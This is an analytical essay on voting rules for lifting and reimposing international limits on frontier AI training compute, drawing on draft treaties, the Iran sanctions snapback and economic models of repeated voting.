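# Unequal Voting Thresholds for Lifting and Reimposing Frontier AI Limits, and the Snapback Precedent

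## How lifting and reimposing a limit can follow different voting rules

An unequal voting threshold is a rule under which a group needs more votes to make a change than to reverse it. Rules that demand more than a simple majority for one kind of decision are common. For example, Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, noted that in nearly a third of American states the legislature could raise taxes only with a majority of three fifths or more. For artificial intelligence (AI), countries would agree to restrict the development of the most powerful systems and require more votes to lift the restriction than to reimpose it. Such a rule would be fairly simple to write, but it is much less clear whether it would hold once governments had strong reasons to get round it.

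No international agreement of this kind is in force, so the evidence on unequal thresholds comes from draft agreements, mathematical models of voting and other fields, above all the sanctions on Iran. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for AI systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should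 push for safer AI* (2026) argues that any such guardrails would need the support of the United States and China.

### Two decisions about one cap

A frontier AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing the most capable AI systems. The usual proposal is a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Total training compute is a key determinant of what a model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and it is easier to measure in advance than ability. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed total, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

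Suppose that a council of states administers a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifting it need not mean abolishing it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements might end, envisions a series of gradual increases and points out that a high enough cap amounts to no cap at all. Say the council raises the figure tenfold. A year later some members see signs of danger and want the old figure back. The council has now faced two separate decisions, and nothing obliges it to use the same voting rule for both. (If it has raised the cap in several steps, the agreement also has to settle which step the cap returns to.)

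The lifting threshold is the number of votes needed to relax or end a limit that is in force. The reimposition threshold is the number needed to restore a limit that the council has relaxed. Each vote also has a default outcome, which applies if the council adopts no decision. The default is normally the status quo, so the limit stays in force if a vote on lifting fails and stays relaxed if a vote on reimposition fails.

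The default in a voting rule is usually whatever is already in place, but Goodin and List observe that the people who write the rule can name any option as the default, and that option then wins even if nobody votes for it. For example, under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the head of the treaty's agency could change the compute cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

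A carve-out is an even narrower decision, which permits a specific activity that the general limit would forbid, such as training one large medical model while the limit still applies to everyone else. Carve-outs need their own voting threshold, and a low one is risky. If a carve-out takes fewer votes than lifting the limit, states that want the limit gone can undo most of it by approving one carve-out after another.

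### An example with fifteen states

In a hypothetical council of fifteen states with one vote each, lifting the cap takes 10 votes and reimposing it takes 8. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, as would the executive council in the annotated draft treaty, but other drafts differ. In the agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, the council would start with only the United States and China and decide by unanimous consensus (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

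A blocking minority is the smallest group of voters that can stop a proposal from passing. With n voters and a threshold of q votes, it has n − q + 1 members. Lifting the cap takes 10 of the 15 votes, so the blocking minority is 15 − 10 + 1 = 6. Six states can keep the cap in place even if the other nine want it gone. Reimposing the cap takes 8 votes, so eight states can bring it back even if the other seven object, and blocking reimposition takes 15 − 8 + 1 = 8 states.

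Although reimposing the cap takes fewer votes than lifting it, the cap's supporters need more states to restore it than to keep it. If five or fewer states favour the cap, the rest can lift it and it stays lifted. If eight or more favour it, it stays in force or comes back. With six or seven, the council's earlier decision stands. For example, if seven states support the cap and two change their minds, support falls to five and the other ten can lift it. If an accident then brings one of the two back, the cap has six supporters. Six would have been enough to keep it in force, but restoring it takes two more votes.

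Where a threshold is a share of all members, a state that abstains or stays away in effect votes no. This helps keep the cap in place when the vote is on lifting it, and relaxed when the vote is on reimposing it. If only the votes cast counted, and the council could meet with ten members present, six votes would be enough to restore the cap.

### Four rules compared

Some designs let one state or official start reimposition without a prior vote by giving a formal notice, called a trigger. The table applies four rules to the same fifteen states.

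| Rule | To lift the cap | To bring it back | Fewest states that can keep it in force | Fewest states that can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thresholds | 8 votes | 8 votes | 8 | 8 |
| Supermajority to lift, majority to reimpose | 10 votes | 8 votes | 6 | 8 |
| Supermajority to lift, single-state trigger with no vote | 10 votes | Notice from one state | 6 | 1 |
| Supermajority to lift, trigger that a later vote can cancel | 10 votes | Notice from one state, unless 10 states then vote to keep the cap lifted | 6 | 6, including the state that gives notice |

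If lifting and reimposing a limit both require a simple majority, the rule treats the two options alike, but the policy can be unstable. When the council splits eight to seven, one government's change of mind reverses the policy, and an election in one member state may reverse it again. Such reversals would be hard to plan around, since the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke. Raising both thresholds to ten votes would stop the swings. It would also protect a relaxed cap as firmly as a strict one, since ten states would have to agree to reimpose the limit.

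No voting rule can avoid this trade-off. Goodin and List proved that a rule cannot combine a veto for minorities, equal treatment of both options and a definite result whenever one side has more votes than the other. An ordinary committee can sometimes give up the definite result and leave a matter open, but the council cannot, because a compute cap is always at some level. If the council gives six states a veto over lifting, it must therefore favour either the cap or whichever option is already in force.

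The second rule, which requires 10 votes to lift the cap and 8 to reimpose it, favours the cap, but supporters still need a majority to restore it after the council has relaxed it. By then, some members' own companies may be training models above the old cap.

A single-state trigger removes that burden, but without restrictions it goes too far. Suppose ten states vote to lift the cap and five vote against. Any of the five can reimpose it the next day by giving notice, so lifting the cap requires unanimity in practice, even though the rule asks for only ten votes. To avoid this, the two thresholds must add up to more than the number of members. Otherwise one group can lift the limit and an entirely separate group can restore it, repeatedly. In a council of fifteen, thresholds of ten and eight meet this condition because they total eighteen, but ten and one total only eleven. Designers who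 want a single-state trigger without this problem have to restrict it, for instance by requiring evidence of a violation or by limiting which states may use it. The literature that Finke surveys includes a technical version of the same power, in which each state would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development alone by withholding its key. Finke assumes that states will not have this ability.

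The fourth rule is a snapback, under which lifted restrictions return automatically after a trigger unless a body votes to keep them lifted. The states that prefer relief must then find the votes, and every abstention helps restore the limit. In the table's version, keeping the limit lifted takes ten votes, so six states can restore it by withholding theirs. In the earlier example, six states could keep the limit in force but could not restore it once it was lifted.

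If eight votes could cancel the trigger, eight states would be needed to keep the reimposition in place. The second rule requires the same number, but here the opponents of reimposition would have to gather the votes.

If some members can veto the council's decisions, a snapback gives them a reverse veto, which they can use to keep or restore restrictions because the council votes on relief and not on the restrictions. A veto-holding state that can also trigger the snapback can therefore reimpose the cap alone, so for that state the fourth rule works like the third. The best-known case is UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which in 2015 endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal between Iran, six powers and the EU. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) triggered the resolution's snapback in August 2025.

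### The case for asymmetry and the case against

The argument for making a cap harder to lift than to restore is that wrongly lifting it may do more harm than wrongly keeping it. If H is the harm from lifting a cap that is still needed, and B is the benefit lost by keeping one that is not, lifting is worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe exceeds H/(H + B), which is 90% when H is nine times B. There are grounds for thinking that H is much larger than B for AI. Containing dangerous capabilities may prove prohibitively difficult, and not training such models would cost far less, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some effects of lifting would also persist after the cap was reimposed. Once developers have openly released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it is not feasible to stop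 people from using it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges. Criminal courts deal with a similar imbalance by presuming innocence, and in a council a supermajority can serve as the standard of proof. In the model that Goodin and List use, where the two possibilities start out equally likely and voters judge independently, voters who are each right 60% of the time give a 60% chance of a correct verdict when they split 8 to 7, and 88% when they split 10 to 5. A real 10 to 5 vote would be weaker evidence because governments do not judge independently. Allies vote together, and so do rivals with the same commercial interests.

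The argument against requiring ten votes to lift a limit is that a minority can prolong one that is no longer needed. If nine of the fifteen states concluded that the danger had passed, the other six could still keep the limit in place, though they could never muster ten votes themselves. Goodin and List argue that a rule favouring a default is arbitrary unless there is a good reason for choosing that default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* likewise notes that such rules do not treat the alternatives equally, though a presumption in favour of one of them may sometimes justify this. The presumption against lifting could be well founded when states sign the agreement and much weaker after ten years of safety research, but the threshold would still be ten votes. Some actors may by then have their own reasons for keeping the cap, and Finke expects that they might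 spend resources to preserve an agreement even after safe and beneficial development has become possible. He also argues that states will want a plausible way out in case their assessment changes, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. If the lifting threshold is very high, the cap may therefore survive every vote and still fail because a powerful member stops complying.

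## What draft AI agreements say about raising and lowering limits

Two draft agreements on frontier AI specify who could change a compute cap, and both require the same votes to raise it as to lower it. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025, and MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise runs above 10²² FLOP. Each would create a technical agency, whose Director-General proposes changes to the cap, and a council of states with power over those changes.

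| Decision | September 2025 draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the cap | Majority of the members voting, in a council of fifteen | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Change the cap in an emergency | Director-General alone, for thirty days | Director-General alone, for thirty days, unless either state vetoes it |
| Exempt a specific activity | Two thirds of the council | Technical agency, unless either state vetoes it |
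| Allow a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical agency; thirty days' silence counts as approval | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Amend the agreement itself | All parties; one objection blocks it | Consensus of the council |

### How six states could raise the cap for everyone

The September draft reserves five council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and fills the other ten by election. Every member has one vote and none has a veto. When the Director-General proposes a new cap, the members have 24 hours to reach a consensus. If they fail, the proposal passes by a majority of the members present and voting.

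The council can meet once two thirds of its 15 members, or ten, are present. Six is a majority of ten, so six states could raise the cap for every country in the treaty, with four voting against and five absent. If the council, like the UN General Assembly, did not count abstainers as voting, four states could raise the cap in a meeting of ten where two voted against and four abstained.

Exempting a single activity would be harder. Under Article IV of the draft, exempting an activity such as medical technology requires a two-thirds majority of the council, and the Director-General must also consider the activity safe. Two thirds of the full council is ten votes, or seven if the fraction applies only to members who attend and there is a bare quorum. A government that wanted to train one large medical model might therefore find it easier to get the cap raised for everyone, which would also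 allow every other model below the new cap.

The six states would still need the Director-General's cooperation, because changes to the cap start with a proposal from that office. The council appoints and recalls the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, so with all fifteen members present, six states can block the recall of one who refuses to propose an increase or a cut. Raising the cap takes eight votes if all fifteen members vote, but six members can prevent any vote by staying away, because the remaining nine are too few for a quorum.

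It is also unclear how large an increase the council could approve. Article XIV lets a council majority change definitions and methods, but a fundamental revision of an article's purpose requires an amendment, which a single party can block. Raising the cap a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would leave the ban in the text but remove most of its effect. Parties would disagree about whether this changed only a number or the article's purpose, and the draft contains no test for deciding. The same proposal could therefore need either six votes or the consent of every party.

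Changes to voting procedures also require an amendment. If the parties decided after signing that lifting the cap should take ten votes, one state that preferred the easier rule could keep it. (When the council recommends an amendment, ninety days without an objection count as consent, so a state does at least have to object openly.)

### A veto for each of two governments

The November agreement avoids the problem of a small majority because the United States and China, the council's only initial members, must both consent. Either government can therefore keep the cap in force, but once both have agreed to relax it, either can also block its return. Each state that later joins the council would add another veto. MIRI's team wants a small council for this reason, arguing that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change.

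According to MIRI's summary, the technical agency may update most definitions and methods subject to a veto, which suggests that routine changes take effect without a vote if neither government objects. This slightly favours whatever the agency proposes, whether that raises or lowers limits. It would matter most for small adjustments that neither government thinks worth disputing.

The rule for supervised training runs gives each government more power than the rule for the cap does. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training site. Their stated task is to check that the code uses only approved techniques, but the article does not restrict the reasons for which either may withhold approval.

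Either government could use this clause to reimpose the cap. Suppose the two governments raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and leave the supervision rule unchanged. A year later, China decides this was a mistake, and its inspectors refuse every run above the old figure. China has then restored the old cap for all new runs by itself, without a council vote and over US objections, even though raising it took both governments. The clause is about verification, so it was probably not intended for this use. Using it this way would also be risky, because American inspectors could respond by refusing all Chinese runs above 10²² FLOP, including ones the old cap allowed.

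In the September draft, by contrast, the agency has thirty days to respond to a reported training run, and the run is approved if it doesn't. The agency can extend the period without limit by giving notice that it needs more time, though states may appeal against excessive delay. An overworked agency would let training go ahead under the September rule but delay it under the November one.

### Emergency changes that lapse

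Both drafts let the Director-General make emergency changes when waiting would pose a security risk, but these changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. A snapback has the opposite default. One actor can start either procedure without a prior vote, but if nobody acts after that, a snapback restores the limit, whereas an emergency cut to the cap expires and the old, looser cap returns.

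For example, the Director-General might cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after a model in training shows dangerous abilities. Under the September draft, supporters of the cut have thirty days to win a majority. Opponents would need eight votes to defeat it in a full meeting, but six could make it lapse by boycotting the council. Under the November agreement, either the United States or China could end the cut by refusing to approve it. Each can also veto the agency's decisions, so it might be able to end the cut before the thirty days are up. The reverse veto in the Iran snapback could instead be used to restore a restriction.

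There is a reasonable case for the thirty-day limit. It prevents the Director-General, an appointed official who could be mistaken or favour one government, from permanently changing the cap, and it gives the council time to examine the evidence. But a justified cut needs more political support after thirty days than it did on the first day, when the danger was fresh.

The agency has another way to stop training, and this one does not expire. Under both drafts, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the agency can order a pause to a training run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe to continue. If it treated all supervised runs above 10²³ FLOP as a class, pausing them would have much the same effect as lowering the cap. Under the November agreement, either government could veto the order.

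Neither draft restricts emergency changes to cuts, so a Director-General could in principle raise the cap on security grounds. For example, a country outside the agreement might be close to building something dangerous, and the members might want a defensive system quickly. The increase would lapse after thirty days, but any model trained in the meantime would still exist. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in thirty days at half its peak speed, so about 7,800 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the normal cap, before the increase expired.

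### Why an unchanged cap becomes looser

A fixed compute limit loosens over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the states signed. After five years, it would produce one that would have taken 243 times as much.

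To keep the limit equally strict, the council would have to cut the number by about two thirds every year. Each cut needs the votes for tightening, so a state that wants a looser limit can block the cuts and wait for more efficient training to weaken it, without winning a vote to lift it. Under the November agreement, one government could do this alone. Both MIRI drafts try to slow the weakening by banning research that makes training more efficient, but the bans would be hard to enforce because research is easier to hide than a large data centre.

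*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews how other proposals handle the same problem. One draft treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, while two researchers on compute thresholds recommend a revision every couple of months. Domestic rules have usually left revisions to officials. The EU's AI Act gives the task to the EU AI Office, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. An official can make a small cut every few months far more easily than a council that needs an agreement each time. But states may be reluctant to give an international official that much power over their own industries.

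### Conditions for lifting and dates for ending

A voting rule determines how many states must agree that a limit is no longer needed, but not what should persuade them. MIRI's paper suggests possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The paper leaves the details open, and governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

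This openness has led to an argument online about whether the agreement has an exit plan. Some critics, who would rather continue development under strict controls than halt it, think it does not. Its defenders reply that the agreement creates a body with the authority to change the rules, which can judge the evidence for safety when researchers produce it and will know more than anyone drafting conditions today. The critics answer that if the body then starts approving more powerful systems, the result is a later start to the controlled development they wanted.

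Both sides have a point. The November agreement has a procedure for lifting the cap but no agreed test, so each government can apply its own standard and veto anything that falls short. The critics also object that the halt would slow the research needed to end it, because some safety experiments require capable models. A defender can answer that a safety team could ask the international body for more compute and have independent researchers confirm the need. But under the November agreement, that would be a carve-out, which either government could veto.

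Finke examines such conditions in more detail. He wants them to track the level of risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is trivial to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe, while progress in safety research tracks the risk better but is harder to measure.

Tests that look precise can also mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that relied on the first result to lift its cap would have lifted it too soon.

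Some conditions for ending a limit would give one state a veto that is not in the voting rules. If the limit ended only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join. Anyone who wanted the limit to continue could also sabotage a condition based on the absence of AI accidents by causing an accident.

Finke himself recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The limit would therefore expire if they agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, whereas MIRI's September draft has unlimited duration, so its cap stays in force when states disagree about lifting it. Finke assumes that the parties are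 China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all. If an extension needed every one of them, a single refusal would be enough to end the limit. As a variation, he suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset could suffice to move to the next phase.

A five-year term would reassure governments that fear being stuck with an outdated limit. But Finke himself points out that with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to train larger models, and everyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to apply pressure.

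Past treaties offer little guidance on how to decide that a limit is no longer needed. Finke surveyed agreements on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for when it should end. They mostly have rules for states that want to leave early. The naval treaty, which limited the size of warships, let a single member lift its limits for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

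Withdrawal from an AI agreement could have a similar effect, because a state that loses a vote on lifting the cap can leave instead. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He wants this option because members may need to respond quickly if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. Without such a country, he would not include a withdrawal clause. Both MIRI drafts require twelve months' notice and make leaving much less attractive. Under the September draft, a departing state would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them, and other members could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

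### Stopping development without a vote

States could also leave the decision to halt development to technical bodies. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which models above a compute threshold would undergo audits. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. If any one institute could order a pause, each member government could in effect trigger one alone through its own institute. Requiring the institutes to agree would make a pause harder to obtain but would also reduce the risk of abuse.

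Safety tests are often inconclusive, and the UK's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model with inconclusive results goes ahead if an institute must show that it is dangerous before pausing it, but waits if the developer must first show that it is safe. Proposals differ on who has the burden of proof, and this choice could matter as much as the number of institutes that must agree.

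Another option is the system of shared hardware keys mentioned earlier, which Finke takes from papers by Aarne and Petrie and by Scher and Thiergart. The default is a halt, since a state could cause one just by withholding its key, without having to persuade a council or prove a violation.

The effect depends on how many keys the chips require. In a group of fifteen states, if large training runs needed all fifteen keys, every state would have to agree to lift the limit, and any one could restore it by withholding its key. These thresholds, fifteen and one, add up to sixteen, just enough to stop separate groups from lifting and restoring the limit in turn. If ten keys were enough, six states would have to withhold theirs to stop a run.

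An important advantage of keys over votes is that a state cannot ignore the result and carry on, but this holds only if nobody can tamper with the chips. MIRI's team considers such technical controls immature and expects that owners could probably get round them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. The November agreement would initially rely on inspectors with physical access instead.

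### Limits proposed by AI companies

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said separately that the limits "can increase over time" as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

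Neither of the proposal's two principles includes a voting rule or a procedure for bringing back an earlier limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could slow a lab down if someone else judged the evidence. But without an outside judge, each lab could decide for itself that it had met the requirement.

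Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He discusses a related plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which labs would individually adopt common limits. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. This plan doesn't involve a vote either. Each lab would be bound by its own promise, and its competitors would have no formal way to make it return to a lower limit.

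The proposed measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. One advantage over a compute cap is that more efficient algorithms would not loosen the limit in the same way, because loss measures the result of training. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. A lab could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable without crossing the limit or needing to ask for it to be raised.

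## What voting models and tax-limit studies show about unequal thresholds

Neither draft treaty sets a higher threshold for raising its cap than for lowering it, so nobody can yet observe how such a rule would work in an AI agreement. Other evidence comes from economists' mathematical models of groups that vote repeatedly on the same question, and from studies of taxes in American states that require more votes to raise taxes than to cut them. The models suggest that an unequal threshold can partly defeat its own purpose, because voters are less willing to make a decision they know will be hard to undo. Findings differ on how well the tax thresholds work, and the most recent studies suggest that the effect fades after about a decade.

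### How much support a lasting relaxation needs

In a hypothetical council of *n* states, *k* want the cap relaxed. Lifting the cap requires *a* votes, and reimposing it requires *b*. We assume for now that every state votes for the option it prefers and that none changes its mind.

The council can lift the cap if k is at least a. After that, n − k states want the cap back, and they can restore it if there are at least b of them. The relaxation therefore lasts only if n − k is less than b, which is the same as saying that k is at least n − b + 1. Since k has to pass both tests, the number of states that must support a lasting relaxation is

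max(a, n − b + 1),

meaning the larger of the two numbers.

With fifteen states and ten votes needed to lift the cap, the two numbers are equal when b is 6. If b is lower, the reimposition threshold becomes the binding rule, and a lasting relaxation needs more than the ten votes written into the agreement. It needs eleven supporters if five states can restore the cap, and all fifteen if one state can.

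| Votes to reimpose (b) | States that must support a relaxation for it to last | Number of supporters at which whichever rule is in force stays | Number of supporters at which the two sides can lift and restore the cap in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 to 9 | None |
| 8 | 10 | 8 or 9 | None |
| 6 | 10 | None | None |
| 5 | 11 | None | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | None | 10 to 12 |
| 1 | 15 | None | 10 to 14 |

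When k is at least n − b + 1 but less than a, the council's previous decision stands, as in the earlier example where six or seven states supported the cap. There are a + b − n − 1 such values of k, as long as that number is positive. Thresholds of ten and eight give two such values, and two thresholds of ten give four.

With thresholds of ten and six, the council's earlier decisions do not affect whether the cap applies. The council relaxes the cap if ten states want it relaxed, and otherwise the cap applies. Six states are enough to keep the cap or bring it back, but they cannot overturn a relaxation that ten states still support.

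A reimposition threshold of six votes out of fifteen would be a submajority rule, the term the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule uses in *Submajority Rules* (2005) for a rule that lets a voting minority change the status quo. Two of his examples come from the US Congress. One fifth of the members present in either chamber can force a roll-call vote, and the House of Representatives has at times let a specified minority force a bill out of committee. In both cases the minority can make the majority take a public position, but the majority still decides the matter. A threshold of six would go further, since the minority could restore the cap. A trigger that a majority of eight could cancel would be closer to Vermeule's examples.

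### Why a state might vote against a cap it wants

The formula only counts votes, on the assumption that a state that prefers the cap today will vote for it. A government that thinks ahead may prefer the cap today and still not vote for it.

Suppose the council has relaxed the cap and training has become dangerous. Reimposing the cap would spare one member state a loss of 8 units. The danger will eventually pass, and the state will lose 2 units for each year the cap stays in place after that. If the state expects the council to lift the cap promptly then, reimposing it is worth +8 and the state votes yes. But if it expects six other states to block lifting for five years, reimposing the cap is worth 8 − (5 × 2) = −2, and the state votes no.

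The break-even point is four blocked years. A state that gives the five-year block a probability of p values reimposition at 8 − 10p, so it votes yes if p is below 80%.

A few states that reason this way can change the result. Suppose nine of the fifteen states agree that the danger is real, and reimposing the cap takes eight votes. If two of the nine vote no because they fear that lifting the cap again would be blocked for a long time, the motion fails with seven votes. The ten-vote lifting threshold was meant to protect the cap, but here it prevents the cap's return. Those two states might have voted yes if lifting took only eight votes.

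Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, worked out what happens when everyone thinks like this. In their basic model, two voters choose between two policies in each of an endless series of periods. Circumstances change at random, so either voter may prefer either policy in a given period, although one voter is always more inclined toward a particular policy than the other is. The policy chosen in one period stays in place until both vote to change it.

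Each voter therefore has to consider both which policy is better now and which one they would rather be stuck with the next time they disagree. So each favours one policy and gives it up only if the other is better by some margin. If I expect you to demand a larger margin, I expect more disagreements, so I care more about which policy is in place when they start, and I demand a larger margin too.

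The effect can be large even when the voters have a lot in common. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical cases, both voters prefer the same policy on average and their preferences conflict only 34% of the time, but they vote against each other 77% of the time. If voters are patient enough and their preferences differ enough, they stop agreeing on any change. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that sufficiently patient voters can reach this gridlock even when their preferences are arbitrarily similar.

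The same logic extends to larger groups because only two members are decisive. If the fifteen states are ranked from most to least eager to relax the cap, lifting it takes ten votes and so depends on the tenth state. Reimposing it takes eight votes, counted from the other end of the ranking, and so depends on the eighth state. The cap changes only when these two states agree, and they behave like the two voters in the basic model. If both thresholds were eight, the eighth state would decide in both directions. It could undo any decision it regretted, so it would have no reason to vote against its current preference. Dziuda and Loeper show that the distortion disappears under simple majority rule.

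### A rule that favours one option can work against it

Dziuda and Loeper also tested an unequal rule directly, in a committee of three. The rule protects one policy by requiring all three votes to replace it but only two to restore it. The middle member leans against the protected policy, and its strongest supporter leans slightly towards it. Under simple majority rule, the unprotected policy would be in force 69% of the time. If everyone voted sincerely, the unequal rule would reduce this to 55%, as its designers would want. But when the members look ahead to later votes, the unprotected policy is in force 99.96% of the time.

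For a frontier AI limit, this would mean that a rule written to protect the cap left it relaxed almost all the time, but the figure describes a very long run. Solving the model with the same numbers shows that the committee would abandon the protected policy about once in 750 periods and return to it about once in two million. If a council with these preferences voted once a year and began with the cap in force, it would probably keep the cap for centuries. Once it relaxed the cap, it would in practice never restore it.

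The two economists later made their general claim more modest. Loeper and Dziuda (2014), in *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment*, still stress that a voting rule that favours a policy can bias the outcome against it. The paper's published successor, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), concludes that strategic voting works against the rule's bias, so earlier research overestimated the effect of such rules. A high lifting threshold is therefore likely to protect the cap less than a simple count of votes suggests, and in some circumstances to backfire.

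*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* also finds that voters become more polarised when the rule requires more consensus, when circumstances are more volatile, and when they expect deeper disagreements in future. Circumstances would probably be volatile for frontier AI, since a new model or a serious accident can change a government's view within months.

Dziuda and Loeper suspect that something similar happens in the US Congress. Some budget provisions that increase the long-term deficit need 60% of the Senate, while provisions that reduce it need a simple majority. Legislators who value public spending may therefore refuse to cut the deficit in good years, knowing how hard it would be to raise spending again. This is plausible, but Dziuda and Loeper do not test it with data.

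Their proofs also rest on assumptions that an AI council might not meet. They exclude rules under which the members who lost a vote could reverse the result alone. With ten votes to lift, that rules out reimposition thresholds below six, so the theorems do not apply to a single-state trigger. They also assume that today's policy does not affect tomorrow's preferences. A relaxed cap probably would, because companies would invest in larger models and then lobby to keep them, making the cap even harder to restore. On the other hand, governments can compensate one another, which the model does not allow, so a state that feared a long block might accept reimposition in exchange for something else.

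One possible remedy is to stop each vote from setting the default for the next. If the policy reverts to the same default at the start of every period, whatever the council chose last time, nobody gains by voting to protect their position in later votes, and in the model everyone votes sincerely. Dziuda and Loeper take this as an argument for sunset clauses, which end a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the example with the loss of 8, suppose that a reimposed cap expired after two years unless the council renewed it. A state could lose at most 4 to needless restriction before the first renewal vote, so reimposing would be worth at least 8 − 4 = +4 over those two years, and the two worried states could vote yes.

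This has a drawback, because somebody has to choose the default, and the best one may vary with circumstances. Dziuda and Loeper find that a default suited to each situation does at least as well as letting the last decision stand, but a single default for all situations can do worse. States would also disagree about the default. Those that feared AI most would want relaxations to expire, while those with the most to gain from it would want restrictions to expire.

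### When easy reimposition makes lifting worthwhile

So far, foresight has been an argument against a high threshold for lifting limits. It can also be an argument for a low threshold for reimposing them, because states may be more willing to try a higher cap if they can quickly restore the lower one.

Suppose a state would gain 3 from lifting the cap if doing so proves safe and lose 10 if it proves dangerous, and the probability of danger is 0.3. The expected value of lifting is (0.7 × 3) − (0.3 × 10) = −0.9, so the state votes to keep the cap. If the council could reimpose the cap quickly enough to reduce the loss from 10 to 4, the expected value would be (0.7 × 3) − (0.3 × 4) = +0.9, and the state would vote to lift it. The loss has to fall below 7 for the state to favor lifting. Whether reimposing the cap could reduce the loss that far depends on how much of the harm it could still undo.

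A low threshold for reimposing the cap may thus lead to more lifting, which some of its supporters might not expect. That is reasonable if the original caution was excessive, but a mistake if states overestimate how quickly they could restore the cap and so vote for a relaxation they would otherwise have refused.

The example also assumes that states restore the cap only when it is needed, which could easily be false if a single state can trigger reimposition. Suppose that when lifting is safe, each of the other fourteen states still has an independent 5% chance of triggering reimposition, and that reimposition wipes out the gain. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The expected value of lifting then falls from +0.9 to about −0.18, and the state again votes to keep the cap. If reimposition required six states, needless reimposition would be much rarer, unless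 the six were allies who usually voted together.

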